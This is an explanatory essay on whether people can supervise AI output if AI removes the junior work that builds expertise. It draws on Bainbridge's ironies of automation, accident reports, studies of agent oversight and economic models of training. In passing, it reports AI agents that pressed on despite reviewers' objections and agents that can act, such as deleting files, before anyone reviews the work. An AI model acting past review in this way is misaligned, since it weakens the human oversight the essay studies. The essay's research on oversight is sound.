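# Does supervising AI require expertise that only hands-on junior work can build?

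## The claim and the four premises it rests on

Law firms have long given contract review to their newest lawyers. A first-year associate reads a sixty-page supply agreement, marks the clauses that put the client at risk, and takes her notes to a partner, who strikes out half of them and adds two that she missed. The review serves the client and also trains the associate. After a few hundred of these she knows, for instance, that a liability cap on page 12 can be worthless if a definition on page 50 means it doesn't cover the most likely losses. Ten years later she is the partner, and an AI system gives her a list of risky clauses within minutes. She has to decide whether the list is right. One day it leaves out a worthless cap, and she notices because she has seen that arrangement before.

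But her firm no longer needs an associate for the first reading, so it isn't clear who will check the list after she retires. The same question comes up wherever beginners learn by doing routine tasks. The Brookings op-ed *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* identifies two purposes of entry-level work: getting routine tasks done and preparing people for advanced roles. An AI system can do the routine tasks without preparing anyone for those roles.

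To supervise an AI system is to set it a task, check what it produces, and correct it or take over when it fails. Junior work is the routine work that an occupation gives to beginners, which yields output and also teaches. With those two terms, the worry becomes an argument with four premises:

1. AI output will need human supervisors for at least as long as it takes to train them.
2. Catching the errors in that output takes knowledge of the work.
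3. That knowledge comes only from doing junior work.
4. AI removes junior work, and nothing replaces it.

If all four premises hold, AI work will at some point need checking by people whom nobody has trained to check it. If one fails, the conclusion doesn't follow, though a weaker version of it might. The first and last premises are also in some tension, because together they require AI to be good enough to do a beginner's work but not good enough to go unchecked, and to stay at that level for years. Systems at that level exist today. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

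### How long AI work will need human checkers

No experiment can settle what AI will need in 2036. The evidence consists of forecasts and of measurements of how much human attention AI work gets now.

The AI laboratories are a reasonable place to look because their staff use the newest systems and know them well. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort its researchers' sessions with coding agents, and found that over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI conceded that part of that gain may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate, according to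 Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), and some of its researchers complained of low-quality output that needs close review. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude was producing so much code by June that human review had become the bottleneck, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. It found people still in control and AI working mostly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

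OpenAI's September figures cover only the tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome. This leaves out the work whose quality is hardest to judge, where a supervisor's knowledge would matter most. A session may also have had no intervention because nobody looked at it closely. Outsiders can check little of what the companies report. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Still, both companies report that people check a great deal of AI work today and that the share needing their help is falling.

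Training an expert is slow by comparison. A doctor in the United States spends four years in medical school and then three to seven in residency. An associate who joins a law firm this autumn would reach the partner's ten years of experience in 2036. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark for that task fifteen months later. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the associate would be in her second year. Fortune (2026) described this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI may miss its target, and progress in AI research may not carry over to contract law, but anyone who designs a ten-year training path now is guessing at what its graduates will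 have to supervise.

The existing stock of experts would also delay a shortage. Suppose that careers in a profession last forty years, people count as experts after ten, and every year's intake is the same size. If hiring stops today and everyone already in training finishes, the number of experts holds steady until 2036, then falls each year by a thirtieth of today's number, reaching half in 2051. On these very simple assumptions, even a complete halt in hiring causes no shortage for a decade, and the damage becomes large only if human checkers are still needed in the 2040s. Growing demand for checkers would bring the shortage forward, and the bottleneck in code review at Anthropic suggests that demand can grow quickly. But an employer who waits for the shortage before training anyone then waits another ten years for the first new expert.

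### What a supervisor has to know

Many researchers assume that people who have never done a kind of work will miss errors in it, as someone who had never reviewed a contract would miss the worthless cap. Ribeiro, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Research with AI*, reviewed 40 studies of scientists who use language models and collected the competencies that the studies call for. Domain expertise and oversight of AI output came up most, with 123 mentions, followed by judgment about when to use AI at all, with 55. The reviewers acknowledge that the count contains duplicates. More importantly, it measures how often the literature names a competency, not whether people who have it catch more errors. A proper test would give the same flawed AI output to groups that differ in their knowledge of the work and count the errors each group finds.

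The result may depend on which part of supervision the test covers. There are at least five, and they call on different knowledge.

Specifying means telling the system what to do. In the contract case, it means deciding which risks the client can't accept. The client's sales director might do that better than any lawyer, even without having drafted a clause.

Monitoring means watching the system while it works and stepping in when something looks wrong. It requires sustained attention and a sense of what a normal run looks like. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a monitoring job erodes the skill it requires. AI may take over much of the monitoring early. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs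 finished models.

Checking a product is sometimes much easier than making it. Anyone can look up whether a cited court case exists. The worthless cap is harder to catch, because nothing on page 12 is wrong and the reviewer has to know that page 50 matters. A checker without her own answer to compare with the machine's is poorly equipped to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

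Diagnosing a fault means finding out why it happened and whether it recurs in the four hundred other contracts the system reviewed that month. To do this, a supervisor needs to know how the parts of the work fit together. She also needs to know how AI systems fail, which junior work done before AI could not have taught her.

Taking over means doing the job oneself, perhaps at short notice. Here the need for hands-on skill is close to a matter of definition.

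One small study suggests that software can do some of these parts without the others. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, a Princeton-led team gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed and rejected both of the agents' papers. AI review tools had already raised many of the same objections during the runs, but the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. So software did much of the fault-finding but didn't supply the judgment to change course. Two cases are weak evidence, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. If the pattern is general, though, human supervisors will spend more of their effort on diagnosis and taking over, where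 hands-on knowledge looks hardest to do without.

### Three meanings of "only"

"That knowledge comes only from doing junior work" can mean that no other route exists, that other routes produce worse supervisors, or that they produce equally good supervisors but cost more. People who discuss the subject switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

One clear example of a group of people who supervise a kind of work well without ever having done it would refute the claim that no other route exists. The best support for the claim is the idea of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that its holder can't fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi named it in the mid-twentieth century, and the usual example is riding a bicycle. Once the partner has found the worthless cap, she can explain it to a trainee, but she may not be able to explain what made her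 turn to page 50 that day, in which case no handbook will contain that knowledge.

If a skill is tacit, a trainee probably needs hands-on practice, meaning that she does the task herself and gets feedback, but she doesn't necessarily need a junior job. She could practise on old contracts with known faults, with no client waiting. Some accounts of how juniors learn don't treat practice as central. McKinsey Quarterly uses the example of Peggy Olson, the secretary who becomes a copywriter in the television series *Mad Men*, and writes that routine work kept her in the room where other people exercised judgment. On that account, the routine work gave her access to the room, and a firm could give trainees that access without the routine work.

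To show that other routes to expertise are worse than hands-on junior work, a researcher has to compare people who trained for the same length of time by different methods and then took the same test. Studies of simulator training come close to this design.

If other routes to expertise merely cost more, the problem is who pays. Clients pay for junior work, which covers part of the cost of training. Once AI produces the same work for almost nothing, training no longer brings in that revenue. The Brookings op-ed takes roughly this view and recommends that law and consulting firms copy the medical residency, in which new doctors are employed to learn by treating real patients under supervision. Residencies are expensive, and American taxpayers subsidise them through Medicare, so the op-ed proposes that firms which automate entry-level roles pay into a common training fund. But a residency is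 itself hands-on work by beginners, so its success in medicine is evidence that an institution can fund such work when the market won't, not that people can learn without it. In the legal version, associates would shadow negotiations and practise courtroom argument instead of reviewing documents. That might make them good negotiators, but it leaves open where they would learn to check an AI system's contract review.

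### Skills that fade and skills that never form

A partner who stops reading contracts herself may get worse at it, which is skill loss. An associate who has had AI since her first day may never form the skill at all. Researchers study skill loss by measuring experienced people before and after they start to rely on a machine, and failure to form a skill by training beginners with and without the machine. Skill loss is probably easier to repair, because people generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The four-premise argument is about beginners, so findings on experienced pilots or doctors bear on it only indirectly, though they matter for how long the current supply of experts will last.

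Studies of beginners have their own measurement problem, because better output with an AI tool is very weak evidence of better unassisted skill. A first-year associate might produce reviews as good as the partner's with the tool, but this assisted performance doesn't show what she could do without it. Psychologists who study training draw a similar line between performance during practice and learning, which shows up later, and the two can move in opposite directions. Students who practise one type of mathematics problem at a time tend to score higher during the session, but lower on a later test, than students who practise the types mixed together.

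The number of the AI system's errors a supervisor catches with her usual tools is a better measure than her unassisted skill, since she will rarely work without tools. A drop in unassisted skill is a problem to the extent that she needs that skill to catch errors, which again depends on what a supervisor has to know.

### Whether the work disappears, and what takes its place

Payroll records and job advertisements can show whether employers hire fewer beginners in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning AI can do, or already does, a large share of the tasks. Kellogg Insight refers to research that finds such a decline, but the Brookings op-ed cautions that labour-market evidence doesn't conclusively show that AI is already taking entry-level jobs.

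Even a definite answer about headcount would leave out what juniors do all day. A law firm could keep hiring associates but have them check AI-generated lists from their first week, so that the jobs survive without the hands-on practice. Another firm could hire half as many and give each of them harder contracts and more of a partner's time, yet it would look worse in payroll data. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to watch trainees at work and ask employers how they have redesigned the jobs.

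## Bainbridge's argument that monitoring erodes the skill it needs

An associate who checks AI-generated lists from her first week has much the same job that control-room operators got when engineers automated their plants. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why that job is harder than it looks. She wrote mainly about process industries such as power generation, where operators had once run the plant by hand and now watched a computer do it.

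### How operators end up with the hardest tasks

Bainbridge starts with designers, who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to replace them with automation. But designers make mistakes too, which can be a major source of trouble in the plant. Operators are also left with the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary set, and designers may have given little thought to what help operators will need with them. In practice, operators have to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

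Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process from one level to another with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. A novice overshoots, and the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially the fine sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a novice. If he takes over, he may make the output swing himself, and then he can't easily tell whether the plant is still faulty or he has overcorrected. He also takes over because something is wrong, so the plant probably needs unusual actions and more skill than on an ordinary day.

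Finding the fault requires knowledge of the process. Bainbridge argued that people recall such knowledge less easily when they rarely use it, and that they develop it only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Trainees who are taught it in a classroom, without practical exercises, won't understand or remember much of it. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but an operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

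There was little evidence for these steps in 1983. The studies of manual control that Bainbridge cited compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show that practice matters but don't track how anyone's skill changes over years of monitoring. Other researchers have since tried to measure the decay in pilots and doctors. Her claim about knowledge is also weaker than the premise that expertise must come from junior work, since she thought it required only practice with feedback.

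### The second generation

So far the argument concerns people who once had the skill. Bainbridge then raised, in a single sentence, a concern about their successors. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and the plants were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

The first people to monitor the process had learned it by running it. Their successors start as monitors and seldom act on the process, so they seldom find out whether an action would have worked and never develop the skill.

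Bainbridge offered no data for this and presented it as a worry people had. But if it's right, early evidence is misleading. After ten good years of automated operation, a plant manager might conclude that monitors don't need manual experience, even though every monitor in those years had it.

Much of what researchers know about supervising AI agents has the same weakness. Of the 21 users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 20 had programmed for at least eight years. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu deliberately chose experienced developers, and 13 of the 17 they interviewed had programmed for at least seven years. Most of these developers learned to program before coding agents existed, and their successors may supervise differently. Friedrichsen calls this the next-generation dilemma in his two 2025 blog posts, *AI and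 the ironies of automation*. He expects that some people will become "AI fixers", who keep doing the work by hand so that they can step in when the AI fails.

### Decisions that nobody can check in time

Bainbridge had a second argument, which would hold even if operators never lost any skill. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, considers more variables and applies its criteria more exactly. The operator therefore can't repeat the calculation in time to check whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough to make them, it's unclear why the operator's judgement should be good enough to approve them.

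*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which something similar happened on a digital stock exchange. Even though the traders had executed trades themselves, they couldn't keep up in real time when they switched to monitoring them. They fell back on watching at a more abstract level, and missed more trades while they worked out what they were seeing.

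Attention also limits how well people can monitor. According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, even a motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

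For the four-premise argument, this means more junior jobs might not be enough. A firm could give every future supervisor ten years of hands-on work and still assign them a checking task that no expert can do.

### Hands-on hours, simulators and their limits

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable and told them to provide simulator practice instead. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simple pictures of the control panel are enough for some fault-finding if the fault shows up in a steady reading. If it shows up only as a change over time, trainees need a simulator that shows the readings changing.

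Trials can test how well simulators work, but no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. Engineers may also predict a fault that has never happened and still not know how the plant would behave. Bainbridge concluded that trainers should teach general strategies, for instance by simulating rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainees don't. Written procedures can't cover every case, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

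These remedies don't solve the problem of speed. Bainbridge wrote that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even when that isn't the most efficient way. The owner then loses some of the efficiency he paid for. Training also gets more expensive as the automation improves, because operators who almost never intervene have to get all their practice from training instead of from handling frequent alarms during normal work.

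### What had changed by 2017

In a 2017 review also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch compared Bainbridge's predictions with what accident investigators had found and judged the problems still unresolved. He worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board.

On one cruise ship, the two senior officers entered the wrong sea conditions into an automated steering system, then left the bridge to the second mate. When the ship began turning too sharply, he switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do, and his corrections made each swing bigger. The ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had predicted almost exactly this kind of oscillation. But the mate also didn't know what settings his superiors had chosen, so the case supports her point about operators lacking a current picture of the system at least as well as her point about lost skill.

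In 2013 a Boeing 777 struck the edge of a runway at San Francisco because its pilots hadn't noticed that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling their speed. Three people died. The airline required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying, which is the opposite of what Bainbridge recommended. Strauch attributes such gaps largely to cost. Training earns no money, so a company has little reason to provide more than the regulator demands.

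Strauch added ironies of his own, including that automation can hide an operator's weakness. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations, both partly because of his instrument approaches, and passed each on the second attempt. A first officer who had flown with him said that he usually let the autopilot fly those approaches. His performance looked fine with that help, which hid his weakness until he had to make an approach in snow, with no view of the ground, and let the speed fall too low.

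Strauch also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored automation controlling it. People probably also pay closer attention when they control a system by hand, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

Yet flying became much safer. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When Strauch wrote his review, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet accident was the one at San Francisco. He credits more reliable equipment and better procedures, oversight and training. People can get worse at catching errors while fewer errors get past them. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from ten in a hundred contracts to one, and the share of errors its reviewers catch falls from 90% to 50%. The number missed still drops,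 from one per hundred contracts to one per two hundred. Bainbridge's argument implies that supervisors will be poorly prepared for the failures that remain, which may be the worst ones, but it doesn't show that the work as a whole gets less safe.

### From the control room to the document

Contract review has no emergencies that must be handled within seconds. The partner can put the AI system's list aside, ask a colleague and finish another day. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, so her argument about takeover is much weaker here. The half-hour limit on attention also seems less relevant, since reading a page of text is different from watching a dial that hardly moves. A reviewer can even rebuild the missing picture of the work by reading, though this may be slow. In one experiment that Simkute and colleagues discuss,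 programmers had no intuition about where the bug might be in AI-generated code, and some restructured or abandoned the code.

But extra time doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. When an oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan in 2010, alarms reached the control room almost immediately. Strauch reports that operators misread them for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps, which pushed out more oil. The supervisors they called in agreed with the wrong diagnosis.

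Reviewers may also be short of time even when there is no emergency. If the AI system reviews four hundred contracts a month and a lawyer needs three hours to check each one properly, the firm needs 1,200 hours of checking a month, or seven to eight full-time lawyers. Friedrichsen points out that companies that want output at superhuman speed need people who can understand it at superhuman speed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that the volume of automated AI research threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the work gets too hard for experts to understand. The partner then faces a milder form of the impossible task, because they can check any one contract but not all of them.

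Programmers can run a test in seconds, but it catches only the kind of fault that somebody thought to test for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they did. Some of the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

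Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because they can hide a fault by compensating for it. This happened on a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine. The autopilot corrected harder and harder until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the plane went into a steep dive. In a contract review, a mistake can stay hidden much longer. An overheating plant will eventually show signs of trouble, but a missed liability cap may not be discovered until a dispute years later, if ever, so the reviewer seldom learns that she missed it. If Bainbridge was right that knowledge needs feedback, checking documents may teach a beginner even less than watching a plant.

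The work also varies more. An operator learns one plant, while a lawyer may check a supply agreement in the morning and a lease in the afternoon. Variety reduces boredom but makes it harder to learn what normal looks like. AI systems still fail often enough to give their supervisors practice, as the frequent interventions at OpenAI suggest, but that practice will become rarer as the systems improve.

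AI agents bring back some of the time pressure, because an agent can do things like delete a file before anyone reviews its work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code let it proceed without approval more often than other users do, but also interrupt it more often. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument directly to agents. They argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished output, so they must assess the work while it runs. They also argue that using agents erodes the abilities this requires, and that beginners may never develop them. Their position paper relies partly on users' own reports of declining attention. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*,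 found similar worries in articles and Reddit discussions by designers of software interfaces, but didn't measure anyone's skill.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. It argues that if people approve agents' code because it looks right and passes its tests, their review gives no real assurance, and agents should do the checking. Bainbridge's question about alarms applies here too, since somebody has to notice when the checking agent fails.

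Mitchell and colleagues would rather preserve people's ability to check AI output. They recommend regular work without AI, which is the office equivalent of Bainbridge's hands-on period, and rotating between doing a task with and without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. But a little distrust of AI output may be useful, and reviewers who later learn which planted errors they missed get some of the feedback that ordinary checking rarely provides.

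## Economic models of juniors who pay for training with routine work

An airline earns nothing from training, as Strauch noted, but a law firm earns money from its trainees from the start. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano writes that a firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. Economists have built several models of what happens to training when AI removes that income.

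### Who pays for skills that a rival can hire

Gary Becker, the economist in Garicano's title, analysed the underlying problem in the 1960s. Most of the skills an associate learns are general, meaning they are worth as much to other law firms as to the one that taught her. If her firm spends $300,000 on teaching her, a rival that spent nothing can offer her a higher salary as soon as she is trained. So firms are reluctant to pay for general training. The associate gets most of the benefit, and she usually pays for it by accepting a salary below the value of her work.

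Suppose a junior lawyer's work brings in $300,000 in her first year, the firm pays her $150,000, and a partner spends time worth $100,000 on teaching her. The firm comes out $50,000 ahead. Then AI takes over most contract review, and her remaining work brings in only $60,000. Teaching her costs as much as before, so the firm would lose $40,000 even if she worked for nothing. The training might still add $2 million to her lifetime earnings, as much as it would have before, so she would gladly pay the firm the $40,000. But she has no savings and needs a salary to live on, so the firm turns her away.

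She could try to borrow for training on the job, since American students already borrow heavily for law school. But it's hard for anyone outside the firm to check what a partner has taught an associate, whereas a lender can check a law degree. The lender also can't seize her training as collateral if she stops paying.

AI may even make the training more valuable. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, studied how automation changed American occupations between 1977 and 2018. Where it removed an occupation's easier tasks, the remaining work demanded more expertise, so fewer people qualified and wages rose. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. They acknowledge that employment could instead have fallen because demand for the clerks' work was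 saturated, and they don't model how people acquire expertise. But if AI changes law in the same way, associates will gain more from training while having less routine work to offer in exchange for it.

### Why a partner teaches slowly

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model the bargain between one senior and one junior who can't commit to staying after she is trained. If the senior taught her everything in the first month, she could leave in the second, so the senior teaches her gradually in exchange for her work. According to Kellogg Insight, this is why the senior wants to stretch out the training.

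AI has two effects in the model. It sets an automation threshold, the level of knowledge a junior needs to outperform AI, and it can make fully trained people more productive. Below the threshold, a junior's work has no value to the senior because AI does it almost for free. Garicano and Rayo combine the two effects in the expertise leverage ratio, the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a junior who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI.

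A simplified version of the model gives the same critical value and shows where it comes from. The associate's knowledge is measured by what she could produce in a year, and the partner keeps all of that output while she trains. Her living expenses and the cost of teaching are ignored. Once fully trained, she produces G a year and keeps it. She can leave at any point and earn, every year from then on, what her knowledge was worth when she left.

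She stays only if finishing is worth at least as much to her as leaving today. Suppose that she and the partner both discount future money at a rate r per year. With s years of training left, she will then leave if she can already produce more than G × e^(−rs). The partner teaches her up to that limit, because teaching her less would give up output for no reason. So her output grows at the rate r throughout her training and reaches G on the last day.

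The partner also chooses the length of the training, T. The associate's output grows at the rate r, but later output is worth less to the partner at the same rate, so every year of training has the same value today. Over T years, the partner gains

T × G × e^(−rT).

An extra year of training gives the partner one more year of output, but the associate has to start from a lower level. The partner gains most when training lasts T = 1/r years, where r is the discount rate. Output that grows continuously at rate r for 1/r years grows by a factor of *e*, so the associate starts at G/e, or about 37% of a trained lawyer's output. With a discount rate of 10%, training takes ten years.

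If the automation threshold is below G/e, AI changes nothing, because the partner would have started the associate above it anyway. If it's above G/e, the partner has to give her more knowledge at the outset to make her useful, and has less left to trade for her work. Training then shrinks to ln(R)/r years, where R is the expertise leverage ratio. The table shows the results for a discount rate of 10%, with the partner's gain in today's money.

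| Output of a novice who just beats AI | Output of a trained lawyer | Ratio | Length of training | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $500,000 | – | 10 years | $1.84 million |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | 5 | 10 years | $1.84 million |
| $250,000 | $500,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $1.73 million |
| $400,000 | $500,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | $0.89 million |
| $400,000 | $1,000,000 | 2.5 | 9.2 years | $3.67 million |

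At a ratio of 5, the partner loses nothing. At a ratio of 2, which is below *e*, training is three years shorter, but the partner loses only 6% of the gain. So the loss doesn't jump when the ratio falls below *e*, at least in this simplified version. It becomes large when AI is nearly as good as a trained lawyer, as in the fourth row. If recruiting and teaching each associate also costs the firm $1 million, it stops hiring them at that point. Advances in AI can therefore lead to what Garicano and Rayo call wholesale career collapse.

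In the last row, AI is as powerful as in the row above, but it also doubles what a trained lawyer produces. The partner gains twice as much as before AI, even though the ratio is still below *e*. A ratio above *e* guarantees that training stays as profitable as it was, but training can also stay that profitable when the ratio is lower.

In what appears to be the earlier version of the paper, subtitled *A Theory of Apprenticeship Viability*, Garicano and Rayo instead defined the ratio as the value of a graduate working with AI relative to the output of AI alone. Kellogg Insight still used that definition in April 2026. The two ratios are the same if a novice who barely beats AI produces about as much as AI alone. They differ if, for example, that novice also becomes more productive by using AI. The critical value is *e* in both versions.

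In the simplified version, the associate always ends up fully trained, and AI shortens her training because it gives the partner less reason to hold knowledge back. If part of the ten years it takes to become a partner is deliberate delay, a firm could train its future supervisors much faster without making them worse. But the simplified version also assumes the partner can hand over any amount of knowledge instantly, whereas the experience of several hundred contracts takes time to acquire. The share of a real apprenticeship that is deliberate delay has to be measured, and it probably varies by profession.

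It's also unclear whether a novice who outperforms AI can supervise it. Garicano describes a "supervision threshold" that separates people who can use AI as a tool from those who compete with it and can't supervise it. But someone who writes worse contracts than an AI system may still notice when it gets a client's business wrong, and someone who writes better ones may miss its errors because she accepts whatever looks professional. The profitability of training depends on whether the novice can outperform AI, while the safety of AI output depends on whether she can catch its errors.

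Rayo told Kellogg Insight that trainees could agree to lower pay for a long period after they finish, or that governments could offer grants or loans. He thought it more reasonable for universities to bring students past the automation threshold before they start work. This wouldn't help in the simplified version of the model, where the partner can already bring a novice up to the threshold for free, but it would help if that first stage takes time and money, which seems likely. Garicano also mentions Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which he says refunds employers up to 90% of wage costs when they provide certified training in judgement.

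### Fewer novices for the best experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) shows that even if firms keep hiring juniors, new automation could leave the next generation of experts less skilled than they would otherwise have been.

People in Ide's model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert, picks up that expert's tacit knowledge, and becomes exactly as skilled. Experts differ in skill, and each expert who runs a business needs several novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't. There are only as many novices as experts, so only the best experts get any.

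Suppose an economy has twelve experts and twelve novices, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they work for. If each expert needs four novices, the three best experts employ all twelve. The next generation then has four people as skilled as each of those three, and nobody as bad as the other nine. The economy grows because novices learn the best experts' skills. If AI takes over one novice's worth of tasks in each business, an expert needs only three novices. The three best experts then employ nine, and the other three novices work for the fourth-best expert. All twelve still do hands-on work, but three of them learn from someone less skilled.

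How much this matters depends on how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. Ide assumes that a few people are far more skilled than most, and measures the thickness of this upper tail with a number θ between 0 and 1. In the long run, the share of experts who are at least k times as skilled as the least skilled expert is k^(−1/θ). With θ = 0.5, the value in Ide's figures, a quarter of experts are at least twice as skilled as the least skilled expert, and a ninth are at least three times as skilled.

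Let n be the number of novices per expert. Only the top 1/n of experts take novices, so the least skilled person in the next generation is as skilled as the least skilled of those experts. That skill level, k, satisfies k^(−1/θ) = 1/n, so k = n^θ. The distribution keeps its shape, so everyone's skill grows by the same factor, and so does output.

With θ = 0.5, output doubles every generation if n = 4 and grows by a factor of about 1.73 if n = 3. If a generation lasts thirty years, reducing n from 4 to 3 lowers growth from 2.3% to 1.8% a year. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because θ = 0.5 isn't estimated from data. If θ were 0.1, experts would be nearly alike and it would hardly matter which of them a novice worked for, so output would grow by only 15% per generation with four novices and 12% with three.

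Output rises at first because machines do the automated tasks better than novices did, and because the novices who move let more experts run a business. If machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over, output in the example with four and three novices immediately rises to 2.3 times what it would have been, then falls behind the path without the new automation after six generations. If machines are only 10% more productive, output rises by 27% and falls behind after two generations. So the worst case is AI that is just good enough for firms to adopt. Even two generations is a long time, because Ide's comparison assumes no other change in technology over that period, and the four-premise argument needs human supervisors to matter for that long.

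The market doesn't correct the loss because wages can't fall below zero. Novices would accept almost any terms to work for the best experts, who therefore have far more applicants than places. Ide cites acceptance rates of 0.6% at McKinsey and 1% at Boston Consulting Group, though he notes that such firms also reject people to select the most able. A top expert deciding whether to replace a novice with a machine compares what each would produce this year. The expert doesn't fully count what the novice would have learned, because the novice can't pay for it. Ide shows that adopting the automation makes society worse off overall if future generations' income is given enough weight.

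Ide's zero wage is usually not literal, and it covers jobs with very long hours for the pay, such as medical residencies and junior posts in banking. But a first-year associate at a large law firm earns a good salary, which the firm could cut a long way before reaching zero. If firms keep salaries high to attract the most able applicants, they could respond to AI by cutting juniors' pay before hiring fewer of them. That would make the wage floor a weaker explanation for lost junior jobs in law than in a profession where beginners already earn very little.

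### When automation gives experts more novices

So far, each expert runs one project at a time. But AI could save experts enough time to run more projects, so the best experts might have more novices in total. Ide calls this the scale effect. If each project needs three novices instead of four, but an expert can now run one and a half projects, that expert has four and a half novices. Growth then speeds up. To break even, an expert has to run one and a third projects, which means spending a quarter less time on each.

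In Ide's model, the scale effect increases the number of novices only if machines are much more productive than novices and automating one task in effect makes the others quicker to supervise too. If the expert's supervision time on a project is simply the sum of the time spent on each task, each novice takes up as many of the expert's hours as before, while machines take up more of the expert's time because they do more of the work. That leaves less time for novices, so their number falls even though AI saves time on every project.

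Ide also assumes that machines need less supervision than novices because they are more productive. That may not be true of current AI, as the bottleneck in code review at Anthropic suggests. An expert who spends the day reviewing AI output has less time for novices. Ide thinks early evidence on junior hiring fits displacement better than it fits a strong scale effect, but he points out that this evidence doesn't track where the affected juniors went. For that, he relies on news reports that some graduates are moving to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

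There is better evidence that a first job has lasting effects. Ide cites Oyer (2006), who found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers years later. This supports the idea that where people start matters, but it doesn't show that their mentors caused the difference. A lower-ranked department may also give a young economist more teaching and less time for research.

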